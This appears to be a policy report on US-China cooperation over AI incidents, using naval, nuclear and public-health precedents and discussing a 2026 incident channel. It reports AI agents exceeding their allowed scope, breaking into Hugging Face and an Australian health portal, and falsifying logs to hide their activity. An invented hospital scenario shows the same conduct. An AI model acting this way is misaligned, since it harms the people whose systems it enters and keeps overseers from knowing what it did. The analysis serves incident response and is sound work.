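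The reviews continued through very bad periods in US-Soviet relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around one US ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer argued against postponement because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more lavish entertainment. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped.

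Winkler found that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. The agreement probably caused part of the decline, but the end of the Vietnam War also helped, because the war had brought the two fleets close together. The 1983 episode is better evidence that the agreement worked, because the Soviet ships changed their behaviour soon after a specific complaint.

The agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. Russian aircraft also flew dangerously close to American ships and planes in 2016 and 2017. The two navies still held their annual consultation in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

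Washington and Beijing signed a weaker agreement in January 1998, which set up military talks on safety at sea. Three years later an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed in 2024. Some American specialists never wanted a closer copy of the Soviet agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argued that it would cast the relationship as a new Cold War, and that international rules on avoiding collisions were already sufficient.

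The US-Soviet reviews seem to have lasted because each navy valued them for its own reasons. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy liked having a relationship with the US Navy that set it apart from the other Soviet services. In 2022, by contrast, Beijing treated the maritime talks as something it could withdraw to punish Washington. It could do the same with the AI incident channel that the two governments have since agreed on.

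### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when it feared that a rogue officer or a terrorist might set off one of its weapons in Europe. It also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities.

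Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say that the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The United States learned little about the Soviet arsenal from the transfer, which required no continuing programme that a later dispute could interrupt.

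Washington did not always help other nuclear powers in this way, even when it had the same interest in their safety. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain why in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by comparing American decisions on whether to share safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He argued that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was, as well as on the wish to make the other side safer.

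A simple lock sits between the weapon and the person who wants to arm it. An American engineer can explain the principle, and the other country can design its own version. More advanced locks are built deep into the warhead, so that tampering disables it. To advise on these, the engineer has to know how the other country's warhead works and may reveal how American warheads work.

Some safety features are part of the warhead's design. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. This depends on how the explosive and the nuclear material are arranged, which is among the most closely guarded facts about a weapon.

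Complex safety technology also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. An engineer may know from experience which test result is a warning sign, and can pass this on only by working with someone on a real problem. Ding argued that sharing such knowledge takes long contact between the two countries' experts. Over time they learn what they can discuss without exposing a design, and each side becomes more confident that the other isn't using safety questions to collect secrets.

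The country receiving help may also fear hidden controls. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistan's nuclear officials feared American locks might contain a secret switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. Beijing raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025. A country can avoid this risk by learning the principle and building the device itself, but it then needs more knowledge from the other country's engineers.

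China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited its test site. The US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reading was doubtful because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns countries without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1994, Los Alamos scientists suspected that China had obtained help from Russia instead. If so, the American refusal did not keep the technology from China, and Washington lost an early chance to build contacts.

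### The weapons laboratories

Those contacts grew anyway. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the exchange, so he is not a neutral witness. He traces it to scientific visits in the 1970s. In 1984 American laboratories began training Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a formal programme in 1994.

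Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, and he wanted the work to include the safety of nuclear weapons. Most of Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department therefore limited the first projects to safeguarding nuclear material and preventing proliferation. In June 1998, after five large workshops, the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

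The limits made the programme less interesting to the people Hecker most wanted to reach. A Chinese laboratory director later told him that only about 100 of the laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related subjects. Most of the others maintained nuclear weapons or did the science behind them. The Americans lost many of their early ties to Chinese weapons scientists once the programme moved towards civilian institutes.

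The visits still taught the Americans a great deal. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues toured the main weapons laboratory at Mianyang, including remote sites in the hills, and found its facilities primitive. Los Alamos had already concluded from earlier talks that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe, and apparently had not designed them for one-point safety. But Chinese openness had limits. The laboratory tested a nuclear device at a distant site that week, and its director did not tell his guests.

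Hecker thinks the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and organised research than in particular facts about weapons. China later built a programme, closely resembling the American one, for maintaining its arsenal without nuclear tests. He offers this as evidence of Chinese ability, but a critic could reasonably count it against the exchange, since knowing how to run a good laboratory helps a rival for much longer than one stolen design. But the exchange was only one of several ways China could learn this. Thousands of Chinese students attended American universities, and the United States openly published descriptions of its methods.

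The exchange collapsed in 1999. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen secrets about the most advanced US weapons, and news reports focused on Los Alamos. The government arrested Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, and held him in solitary confinement. It never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

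A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, which had probably sped up its later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to weigh the value of contacts between the laboratories before ending them. Hecker says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. China did steal secrets, but that does not show that they leaked through the official exchange.

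Beijing cut off contact with the American laboratories. When both sides wanted to resume a few years later, a Chinese general asked Washington to state in writing that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get officials to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial. Hecker explains that the Cox report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, because many people in China believed the scientists had copied their achievements from America.

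Civilian cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security survived. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 a nuclear security training centre planned by the two governments opened near Beijing. Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). Official work on nuclear security has since broken down, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative held unofficial talks between experts at the same centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

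### Disease control in Beijing

American and Chinese health agencies had an easier subject, because a new virus threatens both countries and most of the knowledge needed to fight it is not secret. In the 1990s they studied nearly 250,000 Chinese women and found that folic acid pills taken around the time of conception prevented many serious birth defects. After China hid the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003, the two governments expanded cooperation, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) placed experts in Beijing. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, Chinese scientists quickly published its genome and sent samples of the virus abroad.

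Chinese officials had reason to fear embarrassment and a loss of control over information. For the Americans, much of the benefit was early warning, because an expert working alongside Chinese colleagues may hear of an unusual cluster of cases before any formal report. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to 14 since January 2017. An American epidemiologist embedded in China's disease-control agency was among those who left. She did so in July 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, and the CDC did not replace her.

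The CDC said that the loss of her post had nothing to do with how soon it learned of the outbreak, but nobody can be sure. Local officials in Wuhan silenced doctors and may have kept information from Beijing too, so an adviser in the capital might have heard little. But it was hard to regain access once the crisis had begun. The CDC offered to send a team in early January 2020, but no American government expert joined an official mission until February, when two took part in the World Health Organization's visit.

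### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments command their navies and own or control their nuclear weapons laboratories, but private companies build most advanced AI, and their engineers have commercial as well as national secrets to protect. An American official can promise that a destroyer will keep its distance, but cannot promise in the same way that OpenAI will explain how it secures its agents. Some Chinese companies also hold their senior researchers' passports, which hinders the long contact between engineers that Ding thought essential for complex technology.

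Many AI accidents are also harder to detect than a collision at sea. When two ships collide, both crews know it, and either can take photographs. If an AI agent escapes its test environment inside a company, the other government may never find out, and in that case a yearly review of complaints would miss it.

AI changes much faster than warships or warheads did. The naval rules needed few changes in half a century, and the principle of a weapon lock stayed useful for decades. Los Alamos and its Chinese counterparts took sixteen years to go from first visits to a formal programme. AI developers would develop dozens of models in that time, and a safety method agreed for one kind of model might not work on its successors.

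Software is easy to copy, so sharing it is easier but riskier. The Soviet Union had to build every lock itself, but a Chinese company could install an American safety tool in an afternoon. Britain's AI testing institute published its testing software in 2024, and developers in either country can use it without any agreement between governments. However, a company that shares a tool cannot take it back, as with published model weights.

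The most serious difference is that some safety methods make AI more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them much better at following instructions, and so more useful to customers and armies. That method is already public, so the worry is about newer ones that a leading company has not published.

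Nuclear laboratories also had long experience separating secret work from open work. Los Alamos could show Chinese visitors its basic physics research because it did that research in buildings outside the classified areas. AI companies have no boundary as well established, and the same team may work on both a model's safety and its capabilities.

Fear of war also gave the Cold War agreements an urgency that AI cooperation may lack. Danzig and Laskai observed in 2020 that American thinking about China, unlike earlier thinking about the Soviet Union, did not usually start from the danger of a major war. The American and Soviet navies had also had years of collisions before they negotiated. If officials see AI accidents as a remote danger, they will have less reason to accept the political risk of working with a rival.

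RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the nuclear locks that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer, but should avoid improving Chinese AI in the process. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents than to cooperate on technical matters. It also notes that later cooperation may depend on experts having already worked together, which makes its advice hard to follow completely. The laboratory exchange had this problem when Washington limited it to the safest subjects and lost touch with many of the weapons scientists it had hoped to know better.

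## What have the two governments agreed, and could their incident channel work?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their published versions of the agreement are nearly identical, but neither defines an incident, names the offices that will send and receive warnings, or sets a time limit. Later in the year, American officials also described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. The main evidence for it is a television interview with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

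The channel would be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. It could work if companies reported incidents to their governments within hours and the warnings contained facts the other side could check. American law does not yet require companies to report that quickly.

### The record from Geneva to Washington

| Date and place | Result on AI | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
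| May 2024, Geneva | Exchange of views | Separate statements |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| May 2026, Beijing | Discussion of an official AI dialogue | Press reports |
| 20 September 2026, New York | American proposal for incident warnings | Bessent's remarks |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' accounts |
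| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Call for closer coordination on AI safety | Chinese account |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's remarks the next day |

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. In Geneva the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

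Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. It was also narrow, since either military could still use AI to detect a supposed attack or recommend a response.

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). After meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The report of the meeting by China's Xinhua news agency, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does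 not mention the proposal.

Beijing publicly endorsed the idea less than a week later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as the seventh of eight results from Xi's state visit. The dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. The ministry also said the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

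The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), differs in small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November". The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence" and told reporters only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

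A change in how the governments describe their relationship may matter more. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments put "respect" first. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said respect covers each country's development path and core interests. Beijing could cite that wording against chip controls, although neither government has applied it to the incident channel.

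The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bessent was more specific, suggesting that later discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

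### Shenzhen and the remark about military decisions

Trump and Xi were due to work out the details of the channel in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the leaders met for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss.

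Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention the incident channel, an exchange of testing methods or military decisions.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as telling CNBC the next day that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different commitments. The first would require a human to take part when a drone picks a single target, while the second might only require a human to approve the start of an operation, after which the software could choose the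 targets.

Trump's comments were vaguer. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not answer a request for more detail, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

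Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the three presidents promise a dialogue on nuclear risks but do not mention AI or repeat the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. They could easily have used the declaration to record an agreement on military AI and include Russia in it. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but his remark is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment until Beijing confirms it.

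The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*. Trade may take up most of their time, because they still have to finish a tariff deal and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### What counts as an incident?

The matter became urgent after several accidents involving OpenAI's agents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

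Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

Specialists have suggested very different triggers for a warning. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover cases like those at Hugging Face and in Australia, but Chan's might not, because an agent can break into a computer without doing serious damage.

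Triolo's version could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them closely. But Chan's would be hard to apply, because nobody knows how much harm an agent has done in the first few hours, when a warning is most useful. The governments could instead base reporting on the type of network involved. They might require an immediate warning whenever an agent enters a hospital, power grid, bank or military network without permission, and a monthly list of lesser cases.

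Bessent's phrase about incidents that threaten national security leaves each government to decide what qualifies. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Including stolen models would probably be a mistake, because the two governments already dispute whether Chinese companies copy American models, and accusations of copying would soon fill the channel.

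### Who has to report, and how quickly?

Each government can share only the incidents it knows about. Triolo said both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing reporting rules set very different deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
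| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Operators of affected networks | Four hours for most companies, one hour for critical infrastructure |

The American deadlines suit an investigation better than a crisis. In 15 days, one government could accuse another of an attack, retaliate and face retaliation itself. Even 72 hours is a long time for a hospital that cannot read its test results.

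The California law also leaves out many of the incidents that matter here. It covers a loss of control over a model if someone dies or is hurt, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A company whose agent got into a foreign network but injured nobody might have no duty to report it. Companies that do report an incident tell the state's emergency office, which may inform the federal government but does not have to.

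China's rules require much faster reporting, but mostly from the victim. A Chinese hospital has to tell regulators that someone has broken into its network, while the rules do not clearly require a Chinese AI company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's.

If an American AI agent caused an accident in China, Beijing could therefore hear about it from the victim days before Washington heard from the company. An American official who told the first Chinese caller that he knew nothing might be telling the truth and still sound evasive. Congress could fix part of this with a short rule requiring developers to report any uncontrolled entry into a foreign network within a few hours, even if they know very little.

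### Who answers at the other end?

China has often left American calls unanswered in a crisis. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary. One likely reason is that Chinese officials avoid speaking before their leaders have settled on a position.

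A technical office could avoid some of this difficulty. Triolo suggested dedicated staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wanted designated contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. If the two governments wrote these down in advance, the person on duty in Beijing could acknowledge a warning and ask standard questions without having to seek permission or say who was to blame.

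The office would have to be open at all hours, and both sides should send regular test messages. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour so that they notice if it fails. The office would also need a way to reach company engineers quickly. Lim and Kok point out that private companies have no part in the plan so far, although only a company can see what its agent was told to do.

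Some incidents are too serious for a technical office to handle. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if AI affected nuclear command systems, the news should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Other incidents might involve both the AI channel and the planned military one, such as an AI agent entering a military hospital's computer systems. The American offices running the two channels would then have to agree on the facts before either sent a message, because conflicting accounts would look like a lie.

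### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

The following case is invented. An American company uses AI agents to look for security flaws in a client's medical imaging software. One agent finds a password in the client's files and tries it on a server belonging to a Chinese supplier. The password works, and from that server the agent reaches the network of a large hospital in Chengdu at 1 a.m. on a Saturday.

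The agent does not detect that it has left the area it was supposed to test. It copies files and scans every machine it can find, which overloads the system that delivers laboratory results. The system stops at 1:40, so doctors telephone the laboratory for results, and two urgent operations start late.

The hospital's technicians find the unknown login at 3 a.m. and report it to provincial regulators at 4:30. Investigators can see traffic from an American data centre, copied patient records and deleted logs. They would expect to find this evidence after an attack by an American intelligence agency, but a badly supervised AI agent might also leave it behind, since OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks without anyone telling them to attack.

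The company's monitoring raises an alarm at 5 a.m., early Friday afternoon in California. Engineers stop the agents 20 minutes later but don't yet know why the incident happened or whether anyone has been hurt. Under a rule that allowed 15 days, the company's lawyers might reasonably advise waiting until the engineers knew.

Suppose instead that the company calls the American incident office at 6, and the office warns Beijing at 7. The first message should be short. It should identify the hospital, give the times, confirm that the agents have stopped, explain how to fix the vulnerability they used, and state what the Americans do not know. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message within half an hour and asks for the technical records.

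By noon the company has a fuller account. The table shows what Beijing would need from it.

| What Washington tells Beijing | How Beijing can check it |
|---|---|
| The network addresses the agent used, and when it entered and left | Compare them with the hospital's connection records |
| The password and the supplier's server that let it in | Look for the same login on that server |
| The files it copied and the changes it made | Compare the hospital's machines with its backups |
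| The time the company stopped it | See whether the traffic ended then |
| Two other Chinese networks that the company's agents entered | Search those networks for the same traces |
| The instructions the company gave the agent | Ask for the client's copy of the contract and test plan |

None of this requires the company to reveal how it built or trained the model, but it does expose the company to lawsuits and show Chinese investigators where some of their own networks are weak. Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well the two sides protected such sensitive information. They would at least need to promise not to publish each other's warnings, because American officials would otherwise expect Chinese television to report an honest admission the same day.

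### Telling an accident from an attack

A simple denial would do little to persuade Beijing, because Washington would probably deny an attack whether or not it had carried one out. Suppose Chinese investigators initially think an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect Washington to call the incident an accident in 95 percent of real accidents and 90 percent of attacks. After hearing the denial, they should put the chance of an accident at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

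The two other networks in the table are much better evidence because Beijing had not discovered those intrusions, and an attacker would normally want to keep them secret. If Washington would volunteer such information in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, the chance of an accident rises to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 percent. The numbers are invented, but any warning is more persuasive when someone with something to hide would be less likely to send it.

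An attacker could exploit this by confessing to two unimportant break-ins to protect a third. If Beijing thought Washington might do this in 20 percent of attacks, its confidence would fall to 75 percent. Beijing would then want to search other networks itself before accepting the explanation.

Records can also be false. The company could send a digital fingerprint of its logs with the first message. This is a short code computed from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. When the company handed over the logs a week later, Beijing could use the code to confirm that nobody had edited them since the first message. This would not help if the agent had already falsified the logs, so the most useful records are those the agent could not reach, such as those kept by the data centre's owner and the hospital.

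Even perfect logs could not rule out that an intelligence agency had exploited the accident. Beijing would have to judge that partly by what happened next, including whether the company returned the patient records and whether any turned up elsewhere. Over several incidents, each side could also learn how honest the other's first messages had been. A yearly review, like the one the American and Soviet navies held under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, would let them compare their accounts of what happened.

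The case would be harder with the countries reversed. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they control or rent, so they have records of what their agents do. But if someone in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model that broke into an American hospital, the developer and Beijing might both have no logs, and Beijing could truthfully deny knowing about the attack without being able to prove it. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which suggests that Washington would be quick to blame China.

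### Is this close to the most that relations allow?

McGuire said after the Washington summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

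A channel for warnings requires much less than a treaty, because neither country has to slow its developers, open its data centres or share a safety method. Sun argued that the two sides don't need to trust each other first and only have to accept that they are both vulnerable. This seems right for accidents, since a government that believes its hospitals could be next has a selfish reason to want warnings to get through.

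Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that the channel was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. Events since September give some support to both points. The talks have continued despite the new rule on rented compute and a scandal in which the head of Nvidia resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. But the leaders apparently left Shenzhen without publishing a definition, a contact point or a deadline for the channel, the details that matter most to whether anyone could use it.

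The governments could make the channel harder to suspend than the maritime safety talks were by agreeing that warnings will continue even when other talks stop, and by leaving the daily work to technical staff, whose low profile would make them unlikely to be withdrawn. Officials could write most of these rules without another summit. They could start by rehearsing a case like the one in Chengdu, which would show them within a day which telephone numbers were missing.

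## Which safety work could be shared without helping a rival?

American and Chinese experts could share procedures for handling accidents, methods for checking each other's promises, and tests of everyday reliability without revealing much. Detailed tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network are much harder to share, because they contain some of the knowledge that both governments want to keep from others. Checking promises has become harder because many proposals depend on measuring the computing used to train a model, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year had needed less computing than outsiders thought.

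### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues (2025) identified four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, as a side effect of making it safer. It might help the rival in particular, by giving it knowledge or equipment it lacked. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage an AI attack could do to it. Finally, a partner might abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

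They rated four kinds of research against these risks. Verification research develops ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it does it.

| Research area | Makes all AI more capable | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
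|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were the most suitable areas, though they did not advise against working on the other two. The ratings are their own judgements, and they did not compare the benefits of each area. Two of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists. A security official would probably have rated some of the risks higher than "moderate", the highest rating in the table.

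### The ratings applied to four projects

A joint verification project could design a meter that records how much computing a training run uses. Knowing the total does not help anyone build a better model, so the first two ratings look right. But the designers would have to learn how each side's chips record their work, and one of them could build in a hidden way to make the meter under-report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This suits software better than hardware, because a chip's owner cannot easily confirm that it matches the published design. Installing the meter in a working data centre adds to the risks, because the inspectors who install it will see the centre's security systems.

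The obvious joint project on protocols is a common form for reporting AI incidents, which the new channel between the two governments needs anyway. The main danger is political, because Chinese regulators treat forbidden political content as a security problem and American officials would not want a form that required them to report such content.

Standards for protecting model weights against theft also count as protocols, though their rating of "minimal" is harder to accept. Both governments want to keep weights away from criminals. But if American experts helped a Chinese laboratory secure an unreleased model, American intelligence agencies would find that model harder to study. Bucknall and colleagues say such work would have to stay at the level of general standards and avoid revealing weaknesses in existing systems.

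Infrastructure includes projects with very different risks. Britain's testing software, Inspect, is already public. A shared research cluster, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to the International Space Station, would be far more sensitive. Researchers need many chips to study large models, and they could use the same chips to improve the models. Both sides could watch what ran on the cluster, which would make misuse easier to notice. But Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, so the cluster would help them more than American laboratories even if everyone followed the rules.

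A joint evaluation project could test whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in Chinese and English documents. China has the better experts in Chinese, and the United States in English. Companies in both countries suffer when agents are easy to hijack. The main risk is that criminals might obtain the test attacks before developers fix the weaknesses.

Testers can also give away methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. If an American tester found a similar trick for hacking tasks and shared it, Chinese developers could use it to make their models hack better.

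These examples suggest that the four categories are too broad for deciding what to share. Officials would do better to assess each project separately, and again when it moves from research to use.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that both countries already cared about. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most from 2023 or later. They took government documents from a database of digital policy and a report on AI safety in China, and added company white papers and technical reports on models. They left out local laws, court decisions, think tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling people at home.

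Researchers who read Chinese and English went through the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. They adapted the labels from a Georgetown University system for classifying AI laws and policies. Two of them then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled any differences by discussion. They did not formally measure how often the people labelling the passages agreed with each other.

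| Agreement | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI content; testing models, including by simulated attack |
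| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing; legal liability; trial schemes |

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals. They said standards bodies could work on reliability and resistance to attack, but only for commercial products. They also wanted the industry group that develops labels for AI-generated media to involve Chinese companies. They left newer ideas, such as compute thresholds and using AI to test other AI, to Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments.

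The US and China can name the same risk in their documents but mean different things by it. Both mention dangerous chemicals, for example. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the concern was whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical weapon than it already was with the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss poisons and still help a skilled chemist who asked innocent-looking questions.

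Two countries can also share a concern because each sees the other as the threat. Both sets of documents stress the danger that someone will steal model weights, but American officials may well fear Chinese thieves most, and Chinese officials probably fear American ones most.

Policies also change. Trump has since rescinded the executive order that supplied much of the American evidence. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

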